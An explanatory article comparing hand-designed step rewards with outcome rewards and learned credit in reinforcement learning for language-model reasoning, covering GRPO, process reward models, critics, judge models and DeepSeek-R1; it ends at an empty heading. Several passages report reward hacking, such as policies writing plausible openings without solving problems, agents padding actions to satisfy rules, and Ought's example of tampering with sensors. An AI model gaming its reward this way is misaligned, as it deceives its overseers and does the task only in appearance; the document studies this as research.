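# Hand-designed step rewards and learned credit in reinforcement learning for language model reasoning

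## Assigning credit to the steps of a solution

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Developers use it to improve the reasoning of large language models in mathematics, programming and similar fields, where a model writes out a long solution before it gives an answer. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so it does not determine how much credit each step deserves. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described this problem, known as credit assignment, as how to distribute "the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved". *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) takes his description as its starting point.

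*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a solution to an easy mathematics problem at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Each token is a decision, and a single mark of right or wrong has to cover all of them. Designers have responded in three ways, which share the same basic methods. Some add rewards for intermediate steps, using a standard supplied by people or a separate model. Others reward only the answer. A third group tries to infer which steps helped from the model's own successes and failures.

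### Policy, reward and value

The language model being trained is the *policy*, which takes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token. Sampling from it until it stops produces one complete solution, or *rollout*. A *verifier* then checks whether the final result is correct. It may be a program that compares the answer with a key, or another model that judges it. The verdict determines the *outcome reward*, which in the examples below is 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one.

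The *value* of a partial solution is the probability that the policy will reach a correct result from there. If the policy continued the same partial solution 100 times and 75 of the continuations reached a correct result, the value would be about 0.75. Value depends on the policy as well as the text, since a stronger policy may correctly finish a solution that a weaker one would get wrong.

A step's *advantage* measures how much better it did than expected, and is calculated from value. In most games and in robotics, the world may react unpredictably to an action, but choosing a token in a written solution only adds that token to the text. So when there is no reward before the end, a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, as *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) explains.

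Value cannot be observed directly, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, estimates it with a *critic*, a second model that learns alongside the policy. The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces one number instead of a next token. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between that number and the reward the rollout eventually earns. A critic is often about as large as the policy, so it substantially increases the memory and computation needed for training.

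The update itself has a simple shape, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on these methods, describes as a direction multiplied by a score:

update ∝ average over rollouts of Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt plus everything written before position t, aₜ is the token chosen at that position, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave it. Moving the model's parameters along the gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log π, makes that token more likely. The advantage A sets the size and direction of the move, raising the token's probability if A is positive and lowering it if A is negative. Disagreements over credit assignment are about what value to use for A.

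### One group of eight solutions

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

and every token of the rollout receives it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this practice, one signal from the whole rollout for every token, as the default in language-model training.

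Suppose the verifier accepts two solutions out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token of a correct solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) reduce the formula to one that depends only on the numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Each token gets √(wrong/correct) in a correct solution and −√(correct/wrong) in a wrong one. A lone correct solution among sixteen therefore gets 3.87 per token, while a correct solution in an evenly divided group gets 1.

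The six wrong solutions are attempts at a problem that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses as an illustration. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose the policy solves this problem half the time. Two correct solutions out of eight is then fewer than expected, and exactly two occur in about one group in nine. Suppose also that one of the wrong solutions goes wrong as follows, with these chances of success along the way.

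| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit by change in value | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2. Multiplies out to 5x = 6x − 7, where 6x − 14 is right | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| 3. Rewrites this as 5x + 7 = 6x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4. Answers 7 without checking | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The two kinds of credit are on different scales because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but their patterns can still be compared. GRPO penalizes setting up the equation, the most useful step in the solution, as much as the slip in step 2. Credit by change in value rewards the set-up, penalizes the slip most, gives the harmless rewriting no credit or penalty, and penalizes the last step for losing the remaining chance of catching the mistake. These four credits add up to −0.50, the final reward of 0 minus the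 starting value of 0.50. Credits by change in value always add up to this difference because each step starts at the value where the previous one ended.

Steps like the third are common. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step changed the chance of success on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all.

### Why equal credit works on average

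GRPO also fails to distinguish between the steps of a correct solution. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that if a rollout succeeds because of one good step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and the filler just as strongly as that step.

A reward for the final answer alone can assign credit to individual steps because an update averages over many rollouts, and good steps appear more often in correct solutions. Suppose half of the policy's attempts at the fraction problem open with the right equation and succeed three times in four, while the other half open differently and succeed one time in four. The overall success rate is one half. In a large group the standard deviation is also one half, so a correct solution gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1. The right equation then receives +1 three quarters of the time and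 −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.5. The other openings average −0.5. Filler that doesn't affect the result receives positive and negative credit that cancels out.

Pang and Wang (2026) prove the general result in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. For a token at a given position, the average final reward over all rollouts that pass through it is, by definition, the value just after it. GRPO subtracts the average success rate for the prompt, which leaves the change in value at this token plus the gap between the value just before the token and the value at the start. That gap is the same whichever token the policy chooses next. An equal push on every candidate token leaves their probabilities unchanged, because they must still sum to one, so the gap's contribution to the update averages to zero. The expected GRPO update therefore points in the same direction as an update that used the true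 change in value at every token. It differs only by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the prompt. In the example above, p is one half, so the factor is 2 and the change in value of 0.25 becomes the average push of 0.5.

The proof holds for large groups of rollouts. In a group of G rollouts, sampling error remains and shrinks only in proportion to 1/√G. The proof also leaves out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which are used in practice to stabilize training. Within those limits, it answers the complaint about filler by showing that although equal credit misjudges the steps of a single rollout, the errors average out over many rollouts.

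Some of the averaging happens inside a single group. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, point out that when several rollouts begin with the same words, their effects on those words combine, so the shared beginning in effect receives the average reward of the rollouts that contain it. Suppose the set-up in step 1 appears word for word in four of the eight solutions, including both correct ones. Its tokens receive +1.73 twice and −0.58 twice, an average of +0.58 per appearance, so the group as a whole makes the set-up more likely, even though the wrong solution in the table alone would make it less likely. This result assumes one update per batch of rollouts and equal weight for every token in the batch. The averaging also requires identical wording, so it helps most near the start of solutions, before they diverge. Sullivan and Koller found that such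 overlaps were frequent when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

Equal credit makes updates noisy because each token's update includes the credit that belongs to all the other tokens in the rollout. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this reward aliasing in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. In the table, the set-up earned +0.25 by its own effect, but the three steps after it contributed −0.75, so it receives −0.50. The credit from other tokens averages out over many rollouts, but until then it obscures the token's own effect. Zhang estimates that the variance of the whole update grows in proportion to the number of decisions that share one reward. Zhang still considers equal credit workable for single written solutions, because only a few of their decisions are critical.

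In a control experiment, Li and colleagues multiplied each token's credit by a random weight between 0 and 1. The average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks fell only from 51.3% to 51.1%, which suggests that training can tolerate considerable noise in the credit. Noise of this sort increases the number of samples needed more than it changes the direction of the average update. Assigning credit by the true change in value would avoid much of this noise, but true values are never available, and estimates from a critic or a handful of samples have their own errors.

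Another weakness is that a group produces no update if all eight solutions are wrong, because each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight are right. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, fewer than one group in a hundred produces no update. On a problem that it solves one time in twenty, two thirds of groups produce none. Pang and Wang filter such groups out of training, which keeps them from diluting a batch, but the policy still learns nothing from them. Step scores can still differ within a group in which every answer is wrong, which is part of their appeal on hard problems.

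### Who sets the standard for a good step

Methods of assigning credit to steps differ in many technical details, but mainly in who or what defines a good step and in whether the credit signal stays fixed while the policy trains or changes along with it.

Hand-written rules are the simplest case. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the usual training environment gives 10 points for solving the whole puzzle and 5 for each box in place. The points for single boxes are a step reward. They reflect the rule writer's judgment that a box on its square is progress, though it may not be if it blocks the way for the next one. Pang and Wang dropped those points in their Sokoban runs and gave 0.9 for placing all the boxes and 0.1 for following the required answer format. The format reward is also a hand-written rule, but it concerns the form of the answer.

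Few people could write rules of this kind for mathematical reasoning, so designers turn to a *process reward model* (PRM), a model that scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues had people read solutions line by line and mark each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for instance technically valid but a poor idea). They trained a PRM on the resulting 800,000 labels, from 75,000 solutions, to predict each step's label at the end of the step. They used it to pick the best of many finished solutions but did no reinforcement learning with it. Cheng and colleagues later trained a PRM on the same labels and used its scores as rewards.

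On the fraction problem, a labeller would mark the set-up positive and the slip negative. Lightman and colleagues chose to train only on steps up to the first mistake, so the supervision ends at the slip. If the rewriting in step 3 had appeared in a sound solution, it could also have been marked positive, since it is correct algebra. It gets no credit when credit is measured by change in value. Human labels of this kind measure correctness, and a correct step need not bring the solution closer to the answer.

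Labels can also come from sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a correct answer can be reached. A separate model, the "completer", finished each partial solution eight times. A soft label is the fraction of those attempts that end correctly, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The team trained its PRM on hard labels for convenience. In the example, the chance of recovery after the slip in step 2 is 0.25. If the completer is about as capable as the policy, at least one of its eight attempts will succeed nine times in ten, so the hard label will usually mark the wrong step as good. Although nobody judges the algebra, the standard still comes from outside the training run, because it depends on what another model could do from that point at the time of labelling.

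Most PRMs are thus trained models, but their rewards can still be called "hand-designed" because the standard for a good step comes from people. A network trained on 800,000 human labels applies the labellers' standard, with errors, just as a rule in code applies the programmer's.

A critic is also a trained network that assigns a number to each point of a solution, but it is trained to predict the current policy's success rate from that point and keeps learning as the policy changes. Monte-Carlo credit estimates the same quantity without a second network. For example, VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) samples several continuations from the current policy before and after a step and takes the difference in success rates. Both methods base credit on the policy's own record of right and wrong answers, without anyone specifying what a good step looks like.

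Implicit rewards are harder to classify. The designer trains a language model only on whether whole solutions are right, then computes step scores from its probabilities. The score of a token is proportional to log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the trained model gives the token and π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model. A token scores high if training on outcomes has made it more likely. Zhang traces the idea to work by Rafailov and colleagues on preference training, which showed that such ratios behave like estimates of how good each token is. The scores are based on outcomes, as a critic's are. The signal stays fixed unless the designer keeps training the scoring model on fresh rollouts.

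| Source of step credit | Who or what sets the standard | Frozen or moving |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The designer | Frozen |
| PRM from human labels | The labellers and their instructions | Frozen, unless people label new solutions |
| PRM from sampled labels | Correct answers reached by a separate model | Frozen, unless someone repeats the sampling |
| Critic | The policy's own outcomes | Moving |
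| Monte-Carlo credit | The policy's own outcomes | Moving |
| Implicit rewards | Outcomes of whole solutions | Either |

Zhang argues that a PRM is itself a form of credit assignment, and that research on PRMs and research on critics and sampling are two views of one problem. This describes the mechanics correctly, since each method produces a number to use in place of A, but it leaves out a practical difference. As the policy learns to check its work, the value after a mistake like the one in step 2 rises. A critic that keeps learning can track this change, while a frozen PRM keeps giving the same score. The policy also starts to write solutions unlike any in the PRM's training data, and training steers it towards whatever the PRM overrates.

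The result can be *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the intended task. Cheng and colleagues observed this when they credited each step with the sum of the PRM scores that followed. The opening steps, in which the model lays out its approach, scored well, while the calculation steps could score low, so the policy learned to write the opening without solving the problem.

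## The case for rewarding each step

Supporters of step rewards say that a single verdict on a long solution reveals little about its individual steps. Lightman and colleagues argue that most of a model's solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking another one wrong adds little information. Step labels identify the first error and show that the steps before it were correct. If a policy fails a problem 95% of the time, another failure carries about 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of twenty steps contained the first error adds about 4.3 bits, if the labels are accurate and each step was equally likely to contain that error.

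Step rewards also let a policy learn from problems that it cannot yet solve, on which GRPO gets no signal. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. One pass of GRPO training over the data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the share on DAPO-MATH fell only from 79.2% to 77.5%.

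Step credit estimated from the policy's own successes doesn't help when the policy never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that VinePPO gives a step credit only when the estimated chance of success changes, so every step gets zero if none of the sampled continuations succeed. A person or a separate model can still judge whether the opening steps make sense.

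The remaining argument for step rewards is that a model earns the same outcome reward for a right answer whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading criteria for language models, gives this as the reason for grading steps as well as whole answers. Lightman and colleagues argue that step rewards directly train a model to follow reasoning that people endorse.

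### OpenAI's experiment with human labels

Lightman and colleagues made these arguments in the 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which is still the best-known evidence for them. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 to write each step of a solution on a new line. Labellers then judged the steps. They knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution, since that might have biased them towards one route. Their instructions were to label a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easily checked but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

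To control label quality, the researchers required labellers to agree with them on at least 75% of thirty test questions before starting the main phase, and later removed those whose accuracy slipped. They discarded about a quarter of the labels they collected and released the rest as PRM800K.

The team mostly labelled solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

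The PRM was another fine-tuned copy of GPT-4. It estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the team multiplied these probabilities to rank whole solutions. A single suspected error could therefore greatly lower a solution's score. A ten-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores 0.82, but if one step gets 0.10 instead, the score drops to 0.08.

In the main test, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training, and each method chose one solution per problem. The PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only to predict whether the final answer was right and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from, and the PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. With 100 solutions per exam question, the three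 methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

The PRM only selected among finished solutions from a fixed solver. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, though they call this a natural next step. Such training is a harder test for a PRM, because the solver can learn to produce the kinds of steps the PRM overrates.

The main comparison was also uneven, since the outcome-trained model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random. The team therefore repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every quantity of data. Whole-solution labels also worked better when they came from the large PRM than from an answer key, because the PRM could reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The advantage of step labels over answer checking therefore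 came partly from judging whole solutions more accurately and partly from locating the errors.

An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found step and outcome supervision about equally good on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their data, a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and step supervision pulled ahead as its quantity grew.

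### Performance and safety

OpenAI presented the result as good news for safety as well as accuracy. Safer methods sometimes perform worse, a drawback researchers call an alignment tax, and developers under pressure to release the most capable model may reject them for that reason. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, describes the alignment tax of step supervision as negative, at least in mathematics. Developers would adopt a method that is both safer and more accurate without being pushed to. The announcement adds that nobody knew how far the result would apply outside mathematics.

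Lightman and colleagues cite Ought, a research organization that developed AI tools to support reasoning, for the claim that step supervision is safer. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that any measure of results only approximates what people want, and that a capable enough system will find ways to score well without achieving it, for instance by tampering with sensors. Judging whether the work is done properly avoids relying on such a measure. It also allows training on tasks whose results arrive too late or never, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades. Ought's example is a review of the medical literature, where readers trust the conclusion because the reviewer searched widely and discarded weak studies, not because they later checked the answer.

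Ought's proposal is more demanding than a PRM. Ought would divide a task into parts that people can understand and train each part on its own role, without adjusting it to improve the overall result. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and notes a later name for it, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (MONA). The overseer thinks ahead when approving an action, but the model being trained does not pursue later rewards. A policy trained on the sum of its PRM scores does pursue later rewards, and it can learn to game the PRM. The safety argument therefore supports ordinary step rewards less fully than Ought's design.

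Ought was also less optimistic about performance. It conceded that a system trained as a whole on results could almost always do better on any single metric, and that such systems had displaced more structured ones in vision and language. OpenAI's negative tax seems to contradict this, but OpenAI measured it by selecting among finished solutions, while Ought was discussing training.

### Sources of step rewards

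Hand-written rules take fewer resources than any other source of step rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives format constraints as a typical example. For a model that uses tools or acts in a simulated environment, a rule can check that each command is valid. These rules are consistent and need no labels, but they usually check whether a step has the right form, not whether it helps solve the problem.

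Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, tested a somewhat richer rule in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Each step earned a reward of 1 unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. After 60 rounds of training, the agent completed 11.4% of the tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO without the rule. The agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large.

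*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists people, sampled continuations and judge models as the usual sources of step labels in mathematics. Formal logic can also supply labels for problems that permit it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FOVER, a system that labels steps with proof-checking software such as Isabelle.

Sampling continuations made it practical to label steps in bulk. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, marking a step as good if a separate model could reach the right answer from it. It checked the labels against hand annotations of 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, the automatic labels matched the hand annotations 86% of the time. More continuations lowered the agreement, because they gave the model more chances to recover from a bad step.

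*Math-Shepherd* also used its PRM in reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues did not do, and gave a reward at the end of each step. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. With a single reward at the end of the solution, from a model trained on outcomes, accuracy rose to 31.3% and 81.8%. This is direct evidence that step rewards can improve a policy, but the paper did not compare them with rewards from a program that checks the answer, which most supporters of outcome reward now use.

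### Why sampled labels are noisy

Alibaba's Qwen team reported disappointing results from sampled labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025). The team trained otherwise similar PRMs on labels from different sources and compared them on two tests. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first error in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, the model picks the best of eight solutions, and its choice is graded by the final answer.

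| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Accuracy choosing one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors, although it had far fewer labels and they covered only MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that sampled labels are weaker because they estimate how likely continuations from a step are to succeed, rather than whether the step itself is correct. Sampling can mark bad steps as good, and it can also mark good steps as bad, because a weak model may fail to finish a hard problem from a sound step. The results on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard competition problems, fit this explanation. The PRM trained on sampled labels recognized only 54% of the sound solutions there, compared with 86%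 for the PRM trained on human labels.

The order of the three sources is reversed in the last column, but the differences there are small, and majority voting did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that a substantial share contained flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that correctly rejects such solutions loses points on a test that grades only answers. The 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported comes from the same kind of test, so it measures how well a PRM picks right answers and only indirectly how well it judges steps.

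To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the sampled labels and a judge model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team then applied the same filter to a larger pool and trained a seven-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat the majority vote with 67.6%.

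These findings are evidence against using sampled labels to measure correctness, but they leave open whether a reward should track correctness. A designer who wants to reward progress would prefer an estimate of the chance of success, even a noisy one, to a measure of correctness.

### Judge models and rubrics

Since 2025, many designers have turned to judge models for step rewards. A judge model is a language model prompted with instructions for grading steps. The instructions are often a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, which lets designers reward qualities that no answer key covers.

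*FaithMed* (2026) applies the approach to medical questions that a model answers by searching for evidence. The criteria for a search cover how well it acquires evidence, and those for the step after a successful search cover how well that step appraises and applies what the search found. The judge marks each criterion yes or no. Training then compares the combined score with the scores of other steps taken at a similar point with similar evidence, so a step earns credit for being better than the alternatives.

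Judges can also take later steps into account. *GPRM* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether a step is valid, whether it still helps solve the problem and whether later steps use it reasonably. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench. However, the judge needs the finished solution before it can grade any step.

Fan and colleagues reduced the judge's task to one question per step: given the task and everything done so far, did this step make progress? They put it to a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with a probability, and they gave that model no step labels or further training. If p is its answer for a step, the step's credit is

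credit = (p − mean p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all rollouts for the same task. Training adds this credit, multiplied by a weight, to the usual GRPO advantage. Suppose the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is also 0.3. A step with p = 0.9 gets +2, and a step with p = 0 gets −1. Each step receives credit only for itself, with nothing passed back from later steps, which resembles the short-sighted training that MONA prescribes.

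Steps receive this credit even when every rollout in a group fails. In such groups at the start of ALFWorld training, steps that explored somewhere new, or opened or handled an object, made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the tenth with the most credit. By the end of training with the credit, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed 90.0% of the tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 66.3% for GRPO alone. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the credit raised the success rate from 59.1% to 72.2%.

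The method also had a weakness on WebShop. An untrained agent tends to buy the wrong product, so the judge scored purchases low and searches high, and under the formula above, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues corrected this by comparing each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with purchases. Their method needs no trained PRM, but a designer still has to notice what behavior the scores would encourage.

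### Two practical objections

The older of the two is the labour and computation needed to score each step. PRM800K required about a million human judgments from screened labellers, for one subject and one model's style of writing. Sampled labels replace this labour with computation, but a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations at eight per step. Judges remove the labelling stage but add work during training, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that judges which write out their reasoning are slow. Fan and colleagues avoided most of this delay by asking the judge for only a probability. With a small policy and 128 rollouts per round, scoring took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per run.

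Lightman and colleagues also reply that, without an answer key, a person judging a whole solution has to read it until the first mistake, and so has already done the work of labelling the steps. Outcome labels take much less work than step labels only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Most of the experiments have been in those fields.

The problem of defining a step has been harder to solve. Lightman and colleagues trained their solver to put each step on its own line, and the Qwen team split solutions at blank lines. Neither convention guarantees that a step contains one inference. Liu and colleagues describe several alternatives, including merging neighbouring steps, dividing the text according to the model's confidence and giving every token its own value.

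How a solution is divided into steps changes its reward. Pan and colleagues define the training objective for step rewards as their sum over all steps, so if every acceptable step earns a positive amount, the same argument earns more when the policy splits it into smaller steps. Multiplying the scores has the opposite effect. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, while forty give 0.45. Subtracting the average score, as Fan and colleagues do, reduces the problem because additional steps of average quality then earn nothing. Agents also have a natural unit, one action and the response to it, but long written solutions don't. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor division into steps weakens the credit in their method.

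### Supporters in 2026

Fan and colleagues are the most confident, concluding from two simulated environments and one small policy that "step credit need not be learned: it can be asked for". The Chinese company MiniMax also uses step rewards. Its *Forge* describes the system behind the M2.5 model, which learned from agent tasks with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. The reward has several components, one of which monitors the quality of the model's output throughout a task.

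*ARCO* (2026) instead uses an open model of about the same size as the policy to write a rubric for each step and score the step. Both the rubrics and the scoring change as the policy trains. This addresses the complaint that a fixed PRM falls behind the policy, but it gives up some of the independence that made an outside standard attractive.

Few of these designers would drop the outcome reward. Fan and colleagues add their credit to it. Agrawal and colleagues use ordinary GRPO with the outcome reward if at least one rollout in a group succeeds, and turn to a PRM only if all of them fail. Their method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.8% with GRPO alone to 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a seven-billion-parameter model. When they trained the smaller model only on PRM scores, it averaged 21.7%. This agrees with the survey by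 Liu and colleagues, who find that PRMs are often better than outcome-trained models for selecting solutions but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning.

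## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Supporters of outcome reward want training to reward the result the designer wants. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer and reward the policy only if it is correct. A step reward depends on something that usually accompanies correct answers, such as algebra that a labeller would approve, and a policy can learn to produce that without getting the answers right. Outcome reward avoids this problem as long as the verifier is accurate and a correct answer is all the designer wants.

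When only the final answer is rewarded, nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, or what a good step looks like. The policy can therefore use methods that a grader might reject. Suppose the policy makes the slip in step 2 of the fraction problem and arrives at 7, but then substitutes 7 into the fraction, gets 7/14 instead of 2/5, and starts again. If it then reaches 14, the solution earns the full outcome reward. A PRM that multiplies step scores, as OpenAI's did, would still rank the solution low because of the slip.

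In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that a model explores more freely when it isn't limited to human patterns of reasoning. The supplement adds that worked solutions written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model needs to learn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* makes a similar case for agents, arguing that they should learn planning, perception and tool use together from rewards for correct solutions, without hand-crafted rules.

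Designers who don't grade steps can put their effort into collecting problems and sampling rollouts. Guo and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation than on large-scale human annotation. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that this training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, and over 1.7 times as many for Beam, an October 2026 model whose training sampled more than 100 million rollouts. These figures show the scale at which any reward now has to work, but they don't separate outcome rewards from step rewards.

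### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence for outcome reward comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, skipping the usual stage of training on example solutions. The reward added two rule-based scores with equal weight. The accuracy rule compared a boxed answer with the correct one, or ran the model's program against test cases. The format rule required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, whatever the reasoning contained.

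Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens until update 8,200 and 65,536 afterward. Accuracy and rollout length both jumped when the limit changed.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the human average. During training, the model's solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although the reward did not score either habit directly. In one solution from partway through training, it interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and goes back over the problem from the start.

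R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples in a more natural style, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. The team also added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because readers preferred the result.

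The first round of fine-tuning produced a model that scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. R1-Zero still beat R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%, and on a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.8% to 71.5%. These results fit the hypothesis that human examples limit a model, but they are weak evidence for it because Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the small number of examples, and the later stages changed several things at once.

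R1-Zero's habits may also have come partly from pretraining. According to the supplement, the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematical and programming text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The team therefore ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. Trained with outcome reward, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. Outcome reward can therefore produce large gains in a model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output, though the experiment does not show which habits came from pretraining.

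### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

The supplement's "Unsuccessful Attempts" section gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs. The first two, described earlier, are that steps are hard to define and hard to label accurately at scale. The third is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates the system. The team found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding searches, but judged that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation they required.

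The supplement gives no measurements for this judgment, and the team warns that its failures do not prove that the approach cannot work. The Qwen team's trouble with sampled labels independently supports the second reason. Human labels have errors too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%.

The third reason applies to learned reward models whether they score steps or whole answers. Guo and colleagues chose to use neither kind for reasoning tasks. For general conversation, where no program can check the answer, they did use a model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use risked reward hacking. This part of DeepSeek's case therefore favours rewards computed by a program over rewards from a learned model, even when the program scores steps and the model scores whole answers.

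### DeepSeek's earlier result in favour of step rewards

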